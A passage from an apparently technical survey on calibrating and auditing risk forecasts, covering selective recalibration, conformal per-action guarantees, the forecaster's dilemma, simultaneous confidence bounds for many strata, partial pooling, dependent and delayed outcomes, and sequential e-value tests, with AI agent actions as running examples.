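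To help the selector work on data unlike its training data, the team also trained it on many altered versions of that data, with an option to concentrate on the versions where calibration was worst. For images, the alterations were random chains of operations such as rotation and contrast changes. The tests used 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, on two standard image collections. For lung cancer, the team simulated new populations by changing the weight given to each of 33 hospitals in a training set of 6,282 scans, then tested the selector on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital.

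Selective calibration error, averaged over acceptance rates, was 18% to 25% lower than with common methods such as accepting the most confident forecasts. Some methods that rejected unusual-looking cases led to worse calibration than accepting every case. The lung cancer results varied more between trials because the data set was much smaller.

On the lung scans, selecting by confidence accepted mainly patients with a very low predicted risk of cancer and rejected a disproportionate number of those who later developed it. The trained selector rejected relatively fewer of the patients who later developed cancer, and the risks among the patients it accepted were distributed much like those in the whole population. So although the loss favors confident forecasts, that preference did not dominate the selection here.

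### Training the selector and the calibration map together

Rejecting cases does not correct the forecasts that remain. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a selector together with a calibration map. The map was either Platt scaling or temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw class scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. These maps have too few parameters to fit every region of a complicated data set, but the selector can reject the regions that fit badly, and the map can adjust to the remaining cases.

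In the two-feature example, a selector working alone must keep the inputs with $X_2$ = 1, since only those forecasts are already right. With a sufficiently flexible map, it could instead keep the other inputs, because their forecasts are all too low by a known amount that the map could correct. This would help a user who most needs forecasts for the inputs that the original model got wrong. Fitting either the selector or the map first and then freezing it can rule out such solutions.

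For each accepted case, the training loss penalises high confidence in a wrong answer and low confidence in a right one. Another term penalises any departure from the chosen acceptance rate. Zollo and colleagues target an exact rate because rejecting more cases does not always improve calibration. Removing a forecast that was too high can make calibration worse if it had been offsetting one that was too low. In experiments on medical images and on image classification without task-specific training, the joint method consistently produced lower calibration error than a wide range of alternatives. Much of the possible reduction in error came from the calibration map.

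Selecting cases for better calibration can lower accuracy among the accepted cases. Zollo and colleagues describe two groups of predictions with a stated confidence of 70%, one correct 99% of the time and the other 70% of the time. A selector based on calibration rejects the first group and keeps the second. An agent that chose its actions this way might decline safe actions whose risk it had overestimated and carry out dangerous ones whose risk it had estimated correctly. It would still need a separate rule for how much risk to accept.

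### Abstaining at some horizons

A forecaster that predicts many steps ahead can also decline to predict some or all of them. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to do this in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*. With full abstention, the model predicts every step or none. With partial abstention, it predicts from the first step but may stop early, for example by predicting an athlete's next few seasons but not the end of their career. With interval abstention, it can also start predicting at a later step. This can help just after a road accident, when delays may be harder to predict for the next few minutes than for an hour later.

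The best rule for partial or interval abstention gives a fixed reward γ for each step forecast and subtracts the expected loss at that step. The system picks the permitted stretch with the highest total, or declines to forecast if no total is positive. Suppose the expected losses over five steps are 9, 7, 3, 2 and 2, and γ is 4. The net gains are −5, −3, 1, 2 and 2. Under partial abstention, a forecast must start at the first step, so every permitted stretch has a negative total and the system declines. Under interval abstention, it forecasts steps three to five for a total of 5. The system sets γ so that it forecasts a required share of all steps on average.

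Stradiotti and colleagues report that their methods significantly outperformed existing ones on 24 data sets. However, these methods minimise squared error, which is a different aim from calibration. For example, a method can estimate tomorrow's temperature accurately and still give a badly calibrated probability of frost.

They also pool all horizons when they set the share of steps a system must forecast. A system that must forecast 80% of ten steps could therefore always forecast the first eight and never the last two. If it forecasts the last two only for a few unusually predictable series, its record at those horizons describes only those series. A user who needs long forecasts would want to see both the acceptance rate and the calibration error at each horizon.

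### One action among the accepted cases

Selective calibration pools all the cases the system accepts, so errors for different actions can cancel, as they did in the example of 1,000 actions. Suppose harm follows 4% of 1,900 accepted database queries and 24% of 100 accepted deletions. A 5% forecast for every action matches the overall rate of harm across the 2,000 actions, but it is too high for the queries and too low for the deletions. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not account for differences between sub-populations. The remedy is to require calibration separately for each action among the accepted cases. This is harder to achieve than calibration within fixed groups, because the system's forecasts help decide which action it takes.

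### Prediction sets and guarantees for each action

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem with prediction sets instead of probabilities. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible labels, such as the diagnoses a patient may have. In its basic form, it scores each past case by how implausible the true label was according to the model, takes roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a cutoff, and includes in a new case's set every label that scores below it. The set then contains the true label with probability at least 95%, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then large.

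A cautious decision-maker can use the set by choosing the action whose worst result within it is best. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used four diagnoses from chest X-rays, four actions and these utilities, which ChatGPT generated for earlier work:

| True diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
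| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst results of the four actions are 0, 3, 3 and 7, so the rule chooses additional testing. If it contains only COVID-19, the rule chooses quarantine. With these utilities, any second diagnosis in the set makes testing the better choice.

The worst result in the set for the chosen action is a certificate ν(*X*), a level that the real utility should reach. Write *a*(*X*) for the chosen action, *u* for its utility and α for the permitted failure rate. The marginal guarantee is

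$$P\bigl(u(a(X), Y) \ge \nu(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

At α = 0.05, this permits total failure for a rare action. If a hospital quarantines 2.72% of its patients, all of their certificates could fail and the overall failure rate could still be below 5%. The per-action guarantee that Zhu and colleagues want rules this out:

$$P\bigl(u(a(X), Y) \ge \nu(X) \,\bigm|\, a(X) = a\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } a.$$

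Like decision calibration, it accounts for the actions that forecasts lead to, but it limits how often a bad result occurs instead of predicting the average loss.

The usual way to obtain a guarantee for several groups is to fix the groups and then calibrate each one. That order fails here because the groups depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the prediction sets. Suppose the sets for quarantined patients miss the true diagnosis too often, and an analyst enlarges them. A set that held only COVID-19 may now include pneumonia as well, which moves that patient from the quarantine group to the testing group. The analyst must then check both groups again.

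Zhu and colleagues give each action its own threshold, which controls how large the sets are when the rule chooses that action. Their algorithm repeats the following steps on past cases:

1. Build each case's set at the current thresholds and find the action it leads to.
2. For each action, calculate the share of its cases whose set contains the true label.
3. Raise the action's threshold if this share is below 1 − α, and lower it if the share is above.

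A new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the algorithm runs once for each possible diagnosis, each time adding the patient to the data as if that diagnosis were true. Each run produces a set of diagnoses, and the assumed diagnosis enters the final set if it is in that run's set.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem states that the final set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α for each action. It adds an upper limit of

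$$1 - \alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{(n+1)\,P(a)},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, *n* the number of past cases and *P*(*a*) the probability that the rule takes action *a*. The last term is roughly the number of actions divided by the number of past cases in which the rule would take this one. With four actions, 2,000 past cases and an action taken 2.72% of the time, it is 4/(2,001 × 0.0272), or about 7 points.

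The guarantee of at least 95% coverage holds regardless of this slack, which affects only the limit on how far coverage may exceed 95%. That limit matters because needlessly large sets are uninformative. For the rare action, the upper limit is 102%, which is no constraint because coverage cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the slack to 1 point would take about 14,700 past cases. For an action taken 91% of the time, the slack is already only 0.2 points with 2,000 past cases.

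A more serious problem is that the theorem and its proof condition on different actions. The theorem conditions on the action that the rule picks from the final set, which is the action the patient receives. The proof conditions on the action picked when the algorithm is given the new patient's true diagnosis, and it does not show that the two are the same. Suppose a patient has COVID-19. The run that assumes COVID-19 may produce a set with that diagnosis alone, which leads to quarantine. If the run that assumes pneumonia keeps pneumonia in its own set, the final set contains both diagnoses and the patient goes for testing, but the proof counts this patient under quarantine.

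One assumed label among thousands of cases will often barely change the thresholds, so such mismatches may be rare, but the proof does not limit how often they occur. If the rest of the proof holds, summing its result over all actions still gives 95% coverage for patients as a whole, but the guarantee for each action actually taken needs a further argument.

Even with that argument, the theorem would guarantee the coverage of prediction sets, not the calibration of probabilities. Coverage of 95% among quarantined patients does not make a 30% forecast of COVID-19 correct for the patients who receive it, or limit the harm in the remaining 5% of cases. Two actions can have the same failure rate but very different expected losses if failure causes a day's delay for one and a death for the other.

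### The chest X-ray experiment

In the experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained an image model on 70% of a chest X-ray database, calibrated the sets on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. They set α to 0.05 and averaged the main results over 40 random seeds. The closest competitor was an earlier method that uses the same cautious rule but offers only the marginal guarantee.

| | Marginal method | Per-action method |
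|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses in a set | 3.252 | 3.373 |
| Patients quarantined | 0% | 2.72% |
| Patients sent for additional testing | 68.38% | 91.31% |
| Patients given no action | 30.94% | 4.87% |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |

The sets grew by only 3.7%, and critical errors (actions with highly adverse results) fell by more than 90%. Only the new method ever chose quarantine, for 115 of 4,234 test images. The other methods therefore had no failure rate for quarantine, so a check limited to the actions they took would not have shown that they never chose it.

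However, both methods produced sets with more than three of the four possible diagnoses on average, and the new method sent nine in ten patients for more tests, which may account for much of its safety. Testing everyone would never yield a utility below 4, so a method can have a low rate of critical errors without distinguishing well between patients.

Zhu and colleagues also made a target action progressively rarer in the calibration data, from 5.3% to 0.1%. Coverage for that action stayed between 92.7% and 93.4%, above the marginal method's 87.1% but below the intended 95%. It was already 92.7% before they changed the data. Chance, an incomplete search for the thresholds and the mismatch between actions could each contribute to such a shortfall.

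Each image in the X-ray data came with its diagnosis, so the team could calculate the utility of all four actions. Agents usually lack such complete data. When an agent declines a payment, its log does not show what the payment would have done.

### Sorting cases by outcome

Miscalibration within a group defined in advance, such as one action or one horizon, is an error in the forecasts, because a better forecaster could have used the group label to correct them. The definition of a stratum rules out grouping by outcome, which makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

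Suppose a forecaster announces a 10% chance of a financial crisis every year for a century, and ten crises follow. The forecasts are calibrated. But an inquiry that examines only the ten crisis years finds that the forecaster said 10% each time and the crisis happened each time, an apparent error of 90 points. For any calibrated forecaster, the average forecast among the events that happened is

$$E[p \mid Y = 1] = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{E[p]}.$$

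A calibrated forecaster's average forecast before events that occur reaches 100% only if every forecast is 0% or 100%. If a forecaster says 5% half the time and 35% the other half, and the events happen at those rates, the average is 31%. A forecaster who always says 100% also averages 100%, however rarely the events happen.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem after the choice it forces on forecasters. If the public checks forecasts only after disasters, an honest forecaster will seem incompetent beside one who always predicts calamity. They cite the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. The public had received no warning, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

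Lerch and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and a larger amount of random noise. The first forecaster knows the signal and predicts it. The second always predicts the long-run average. The third, the extremist, knows the signal but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives the forecasters' average absolute errors.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
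|---|---|---|
| Predicts the signal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Predicts the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Adds 2.5 to the signal | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is the best forecaster for the largest 5% of outcomes, though by far the worst over all outcomes. Outcomes in the top 5% are usually there partly because of noise, which nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the signal averages 0.67, so the best possible forecast is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is too high by only 1.17.

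*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows the same effect in supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, since sales cannot be negative, so a manager who examines only those items will always conclude that the forecasts were too high. Tichy recommends grouping items by their forecast and comparing it with average sales in each group. Items with a forecast of ten, for example, should sell about ten on average.

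The same distortion arises when outcomes affect which cases are recorded. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a calibrated 10% forecast of harm, and users report 80 of the 100 harmful actions and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Harm then appears in 47% of the reports, so the forecasts look 37 points too low. The reports can still help engineers learn how particular failures happened, but estimating calibration requires a sample of actions chosen without regard to outcome.

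## Confidence bounds that hold for all strata at once

Even in such a sample, the observed frequency of harm in a stratum will rarely match the average forecast exactly, because of chance. A confidence bound limits how far the observed frequency can plausibly be from the true frequency. An auditor who checks many strata needs **simultaneous confidence bounds**, which all hold at once with a stated probability. If the auditor used a separate 95% interval for each of 60 strata, on average three would miss the true frequency.

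### The price of 60 strata

Let stratum *s* contain *n* cases with independent outcomes. The observed bias is the average difference between outcome and forecast,

$$\hat b_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - p_i),$$

and the true bias $b_s$ is its expected value with the forecasts held fixed. Each difference can take only two values, $-p_i$ and $1-p_i$, which are exactly 1 apart. For averages of such terms, Hoeffding's inequality states that

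$$P\bigl(|\hat b_s - b_s| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The chance that at least one of *K* bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. This rule is called the union bound, and for *K* strata of equal size it gives $2Ke^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to the permitted error δ and solving for *t* gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every stratum's true bias lies within this half-width *t* of its observed bias. If the strata differ in size, each has its own *t*, calculated from its own *n*.

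Four action classes, three consequence classes and five horizons make 60 strata. The table gives the half-widths at 95% confidence for 60,000 cases spread evenly among them.

| Audit | Number of bounds | Cases per bound | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases pooled | 1 | 60,000 | 0.0055 |
| One stratum alone | 1 | 1,000 | 0.043 |
| All 60 strata together | 60 | 1,000 | 0.062 |
| All 60 strata, each cut into ten probability bins | 600 | 100 | 0.22 |

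The number of strata has little effect on the width of the bounds, because *K* appears only inside a logarithm. Requiring all 60 bounds to hold together widens each by 45%, whereas moving from the pooled sample to a single stratum makes the bound almost eight times as wide. If the 600 bounds in the last row had 1,000 cases each, their half-width would be only 0.071. The rest of the increase comes from the smaller samples. Sample sizes for multicalibration follow the same pattern. For a finite set of candidate models, *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) reduces the required sample size so that it grows only in inverse proportion to a group's share of the population.

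By the same formula, an auditor who wants a half-width of 5 points needs 738 cases for the pooled audit, about 93,000 in total across the 60 strata, and 1.2 million in total across the 600 bins.

The union bound holds even if the strata overlap. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) makes this point about an audit of simulated patients in which several intervals use the same observations. Our auditor could therefore add the 12 broader groups (each action class, each consequence class and each horizon) to the list of 60. This would widen the bounds for the original strata only slightly, from 0.062 to 0.063. However, the auditor must write the list before seeing the outcomes.

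Repeated audits also have to share the permitted error. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives audit *j* a share proportional to 1/*j*². These shares have a finite sum, so the total error stays within the permitted amount however many audits are run. The first audit gets 61% of the permitted error and the tenth gets 0.6%. If each audit covers our 60 strata with 1,000 fresh cases per stratum, the half-width at the tenth audit is 0.080.

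All these bounds are on a stratum's average bias, in which overestimates and underestimates can still cancel, so an auditor might want the ten bins even though they widen the bounds.

### Rare strata

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable outcomes possible, which occur at a harm rate of 50%. When harm is rare, it gives needlessly wide bounds. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the probabilities of the counts themselves. If *n* independent cases from a stratum bring no harm, the upper bound *u* on its harm rate is the solution of

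$$(1-u)^n = \delta.$$

A rate above *u* would have produced so clean a record with probability less than δ.

For 30 cases without harm, the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 9.5%, compared with 22% from the one-sided Hoeffding bound. If the 5% error probability is split equally across 60 strata, each gets δ = 0.05/60 and the exact bound rises to 21%. If the average forecast in this stratum was 12%, an auditor who had planned to test only this stratum could conclude that the forecasts were too high, but an auditor testing all 60 could not.

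The next table gives the number of cases needed to certify that harm occurs less than 1% of the time.

| Harms observed | One stratum alone | One of 60 strata |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 706 |
| 1 | 473 | 940 |

With no harm observed, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 and 35,000 cases. Collecting even 299 cases of database overwrites would take about 150 years at two a year, so any assurance about that stratum must come from simulated tests or from assumptions that link it to other strata.

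Auditors who pay to learn each case's outcome can sample more cases where errors are more serious. To minimise the sum of share × severity × half-width over all strata, they should make each stratum's sample size proportional to (share × severity)^(2/3). If irreversible harm is 100 times as severe as reversible harm and the strata have equal shares, the irreversible stratum should get about 22 times as many cases. This uneven sampling does not distort the results, because the auditor knows each case's stratum before learning its outcome.

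Some audits leave out strata with too little data. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, test a group for bias only if it has at least 100 cases and the forecasts imply at least ten events and ten non-events. They report the other groups as untested. The rule does not depend on outcomes, so an auditor cannot use it to drop an unwelcome result.

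However, the rule can miss large errors in forecasts of grave harms. If a model forecasts a 0.1% chance of harm for each of 1,000 irreversible actions, the expected number of harmful events is only one, so the rule leaves the group untested even if harm followed 100 of the actions. An exact binomial bound would reveal the error, so the two methods work best together.

### Bonferroni, Holm and the bootstrap maximum

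A Bonferroni correction divides δ equally among *K* tests. For each stratum, the auditor calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the forecasts were calibrated. With 60 strata and δ = 0.05, the auditor flags every stratum with a p-value of at most 0.05/60, or about 0.00083.

Holm's method flags at least as many strata as Bonferroni without raising the chance of a false flag. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 0.05/59, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.0005, 0.00084 and 0.002, Bonferroni flags one stratum and Holm flags two. The gain is small unless many strata are miscalibrated, because the threshold is still only 0.0017 after 30 flags. Holm also gives no simple intervals to go with its decisions, so an operator who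 wants to know how large the error might be in an unflagged stratum needs another method.

Both corrections work under any dependence between strata because they assume the worst case. A bootstrap maximum method instead estimates the dependence from the data. Modenesi and colleagues divide each group's observed bias by its standard error, then simulate how large the largest of these ratios would be if no group had any bias. In each of 4,999 rounds, they give every independent unit, such as a hospital, one random weight that applies to all its cases, and record the largest ratio over all groups. A high percentile of these maxima sets the width of every interval.

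For 60 separate strata with independent cases, the method offers almost no advantage over Bonferroni intervals. If the estimates are normally distributed, Bonferroni intervals extend 3.34 standard errors on each side, and intervals based on the exact distribution of the maximum extend 3.33, compared with 1.96 for one stratum alone. The method helps more when groups overlap heavily, because their errors are then positively correlated.

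Basing the intervals on standard errors narrows them more than refining the correction does. At a harm rate of 10%, 1,000 cases have a standard error of 0.95 points, so the Bonferroni interval is ±3.2 points, about half as wide as the Hoeffding interval. But standard errors can be misleading when events are rare. If 100 cases with forecasts of 5% result in no harm, the ordinary standard error is zero, and the gap of 5 points looks infinitely significant. Modenesi and colleagues therefore never let the standard error fall below the value implied by the forecasts, which here is 2.2 points. The gap is then 2.3 standard errors, too small to flag among 60 strata.

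In simulations with independent cases and no planted error, their combined audit raised a false flag in 3.1% to 5.3% of trials, against a target of 5%. They also applied it to public synthetic data based on patients considered for a care-management programme. The audited model converted a commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Its average error was −0.003 conditions, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.042. But it predicted 0.78 conditions too few for the third of records that had hypertension and many earlier conditions, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in each of the four healthier groups. They used outcomes from one part of the data to define these groups and outcomes from another part to test them.

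An unflagged stratum may be well calibrated or may have too few cases to reveal an error. The intervals distinguish the two. For a second model, trained to predict illness directly, every interval in the same five groups lay within ±0.25 conditions, which rules out larger average errors. An interval of ±2 conditions would also have raised no flag, but it would have been compatible with average errors as large as two conditions.

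### Bands for the whole calibration curve

Bins reveal errors that cancel within a stratum, but their boundaries are arbitrary. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the whole calibration curve, the function *p*(*x*) that gives the true frequency of the event among cases with forecast *x*. The method assumes that outcomes are independent and that the curve never falls as the forecast rises.

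Suppose the auditor takes all cases with forecasts from 10% to 20%. If the curve never falls, each of these cases has a true probability of at least *p*(10%). An exact upper bound calculated from their outcomes is therefore an upper bound on *p*(10%) and on the curve at every lower forecast. Similarly, the exact lower bound applies to *p*(20%) and to the curve at every higher forecast. The method repeats this for every run of neighbouring forecasts. At each point, the band extends from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound.

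With *N* distinct forecast values there are *N*(*N* + 1)/2 runs, each with two bounds, so each bound gets an error probability of δ/(*N*² + *N*). For 1,000 distinct values, there are about a million bounds. A run without any events needs only 5.6 times as many cases to give the same upper bound as it would alone, because the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of bounds.

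Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 cases for a usefully narrow band. Separate bands for each of our 60 strata would therefore need at least 300,000 cases, five times as many as in the example. The bands are narrower where the true probability is near 0% or 100%, which helps with rare harms.

A band can also support the claim that a forecaster is well calibrated. If a 95% band stays within 2 percentage points of the diagonal, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the forecasts are nowhere more than 2 points off. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts forecasts into bins and tests all the gaps between forecast and observed frequencies together, can only reject calibration or fail to reject it. In large samples, it rejects almost every model, however small the errors. For one model of low birth weight, the test clearly rejected calibration although the diagonal lay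 inside the band everywhere.

The assumption that the calibration curve rises can fail in a pooled sample. For example, if an agent's 20% forecasts mostly concern deletions and its 30% forecasts mostly concern harmless edits, harm may be more common at 20% than at 30%. The assumption is more plausible within a stratum, and a strong violation can be detected if it makes the upper and lower bounds cross.

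*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, 2025) extends the method from yes-or-no events to counts and amounts. An auditor could use it to check forecasts of the number of failures or the money lost, if the outcomes follow a known type of distribution. The paper also shows that no choice of runs is best in general. Using more runs gives more bounds to choose from but leaves each with a smaller share of the permitted error.

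### Bounds for binned probabilities

When scores are continuous and no two cases share one, the outcome frequency at a given score can't be estimated without an assumption about the curve's shape, because cases at neighbouring scores could behave quite differently. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that, as a result, no calibration method that always gives different scores different probabilities, as Platt scaling and temperature scaling do, can guarantee that its error shrinks to zero for every model and every distribution of data. These methods may still work well on particular data, but showing this requires assumptions about the data.

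Binning makes scores repeat, so a guarantee becomes possible. Let bin *b* contain $N_b$ cases with observed frequency $\hat\pi_b$, true frequency $\pi_b$ and observed variance $\hat V_b = \hat\pi_b(1-\hat\pi_b)$. For *B* bins fixed in advance, Gupta and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\pi_b - \hat\pi_b| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b \ln(3B/\delta)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\delta)}{N_b}$$

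for every bin at once. Histogram binning therefore has an error no larger than the widest of these bounds.

The variance term makes the bound narrow for large bins with rare events. With 60 bins of 10,000 cases and an observed harm rate of 1%, its half-width is 0.0065, a third of Hoeffding's 0.020. With 60 bins of 1,000 cases and a rate of 10%, the two half-widths are about equal. With 600 bins of 100 cases, the second term alone is 0.31, so Hoeffding's bound is narrower, at 0.22.

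To avoid nearly empty bins, Gupta and colleagues use a small part of the data to choose boundaries that give the bins about equal numbers of cases, and the rest to estimate the frequencies. They also give a version of the confidence interval that remains valid at every sample size simultaneously, for auditors who keep collecting cases until the interval is narrow enough. At 1,000 cases per bin, 60 bins and a harm rate of 10%, its half-width is about 0.13, twice that of the version for a fixed sample size. They describe the loss of precision as small, which is true of the rate at which the interval narrows as data accumulate, but not of its width in this example.

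### Why small strata look worse than they are

Because chance gaps do not cancel in estimated ECE, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a value above zero. In a bin of *n* cases with forecast *p*, the expected size of the chance gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Sampling error alone gives calibrated forecasts, spread evenly between 0% and 100% and sorted into ten bins, an average ECE of about 0.4 points for all 60,000 cases and 3.1 points for a stratum of 1,000. An auditor who compared the two directly would wrongly conclude that calibration was worse inside the strata.

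Binning also causes an error in the other direction, because gaps of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates this binning bias from the statistical bias of a finite sample. Using more bins reduces the binning bias but increases the statistical bias. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version of ECE based on squared gaps, that reliable estimation without further assumptions requires the number of bins to grow more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many cases would support only twice as many bins.

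An auditor can measure the statistical bias in estimated ECE by simulation. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) constructs data sets whose true calibration error is known, estimates ECE on each and compares the average estimate with the true value. For a single stratum, the auditor can keep the real forecasts, simulate outcomes many times using those forecasts as the true probabilities, and record the ECE each time. The simulated ECEs show what a calibrated forecaster would get with that sample, so only an observed ECE well above them is evidence of miscalibration.

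Choosing the worst stratum adds another upward bias. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 10% in 60 strata of 1,000 cases each. In half of all audits, the largest gap between the forecast and the observed frequency will be at least 2.4 points. With 100 cases per stratum, it will be at least about 7.6 points. If the auditor collects new data for the worst stratum, its gap will probably shrink even if the forecaster hasn't changed. A fair estimate of the error in the worst stratum therefore requires either data not used to select it or a bound that holds for all strata at once.

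### What partial pooling gains and gives up

Partial pooling reduces this noise by moving each stratum's estimate towards the average of all strata. If $\bar b$ is the average bias, the pooled estimate is

$$\tilde b_s = w_s \hat b_s + (1-w_s)\,\bar b, \qquad w_s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_s},$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true biases across strata and σ² is the variance of a single outcome. A large stratum keeps most of its own estimate, while a small one moves most of the way to the average.

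With a harm rate of 10%, an average bias of zero and a τ of 2 points, a stratum with 1,000 cases gets a weight of 0.82, and one with 30 cases gets 0.12. If the smaller stratum has an observed gap of 20 points, its pooled estimate is 2.4 points. Over many strata of 30 cases, pooling reduces the typical error of the estimate from 5.5 points to 1.9.

Pooling improves estimates on average but makes them worse for unusual strata. Suppose the stratum with 30 cases contains irreversible actions and its true bias is 36 points, as in the example of 1,000 actions. With the same weight, the pooled estimate would average only 4.2 points. Pooling is most likely to worsen the estimates for rare and dangerous strata, because they have few cases and may differ most from the others. Pooling irreversible actions only with other irreversible actions reduces the problem, but it requires enough such strata to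 estimate τ.

Partial pooling helps estimate a correction when data are scarce. Its intervals are usually correct for a stated share of strata on average, but they carry no guarantee for any particular stratum. An operator who wants assurance about irreversible payments therefore still needs a bound calculated from data on those payments.

### Overlapping windows and shared outcomes

Every calculation so far has treated the cases as independent, but forecasts at long horizons rarely are. Someone who forecasts the probability of a market crash within the next 30 days, and does so daily, makes 365 forecasts a year, but consecutive forecasts share 29 of their 30 days. A single crash can fall within the windows of up to 30 forecasts, and a year contains only about 12 windows that don't overlap.

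Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width for the average bias of 7 points with *n* = 365 and 39 points with *n* = 12. An auditor can use all the forecasts by averaging over the 30 possible sets of separate windows, but the guaranteed half-width is still about 39 points. This guarantee also assumes that separate windows are independent, which may be false if a crisis lasts for months. In the audit of 60 strata, the 1,000 cases in a stratum at the longest horizon may therefore hold far less information than 1,000 independent cases.

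Repeated forecasts within an agent's run cause a similar problem. Suppose the 60,000 forecasts come from 300 runs of 200 steps, and at each step the agent forecasts whether the run will end with a corrupted database. All 200 forecasts in a run share one outcome, so the audit has 300 outcomes. If the auditor draws one step at random from each run, the pooled half-width is 0.078, compared with 0.0055 in the first table.

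Runs of unequal length reduce the information further. Modenesi and colleagues measure this with an effective number of units,

$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_h n_h\bigr)^2}{\sum_h n_h^2},$$

where $n_h$ is the number of cases from unit *h*. If one run supplies 500 steps and 19 others supply ten each, the 20 runs are as concentrated as 1.9 runs of equal length. When hospitals are the units, their audit requires at least 15 distinct units and ten effective ones in a group, and no hospital may supply more than 20% of its cases.

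Adjusting the bootstrap for dependence did not fully solve the problem. In simulations with 150 units of unequal size and no planted error, the combined audit raised a false flag in 9.1% of trials, even though the team had already made the test stricter for such data. The team later estimated how strict the test needs to be, but has not yet confirmed that estimate on new simulations. A union bound doesn't help here. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) uses one to obtain simultaneous intervals for several groups, and notes that it allows for dependence between groups but not within hospitals.

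### Outcomes that arrive late

When a forecast is for harm within 30 days, a harm is known as soon as it occurs, but the absence of harm is known only after the full 30 days. An audit that includes every case with a known outcome therefore overstates the rate of harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calibrated forecasts of 10%, spread evenly over 60 days, and harms occur evenly over the 30 days after each forecast. On day 60, the older 500 cases are complete, with 50 harms. Of the newer 500, about 25 have already led to harm, and the rest are undecided. The audit then has 75 harms among 525 known outcomes, or 14%, so the forecasts look 4 points too low.

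The bias reverses if success shows early and harm appears late, as when corrupted data go unnoticed for weeks. Selecting cases by forecast date and waiting until the full horizon has passed corrects the bias in either direction. In the example, this leaves the older 500 cases, which give the correct frequency of 10%.

When some outcomes are never observed, the auditor can calculate the frequency of harm twice, first counting all the missing cases as harms and then counting none of them, and report both results. If 50 of 1,000 outcomes are missing, the two frequencies differ by 5 percentage points. A larger sample narrows this gap only if a smaller share of its outcomes is missing.

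### Tests that continue as forecasts arrive

If an auditor waits for a fixed sample size, the forecasts can cause damage in the meantime. But an auditor who applies an ordinary test every day and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject a good forecaster. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this problem with e-values, which are non-negative statistics with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

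Their tests cover forecasts of quantities, but the idea is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the forecast *p* by naming another probability *q* before the outcome is known. The capital is multiplied by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. If *p* is correct given the past, the expected multiplier is

$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1,$$

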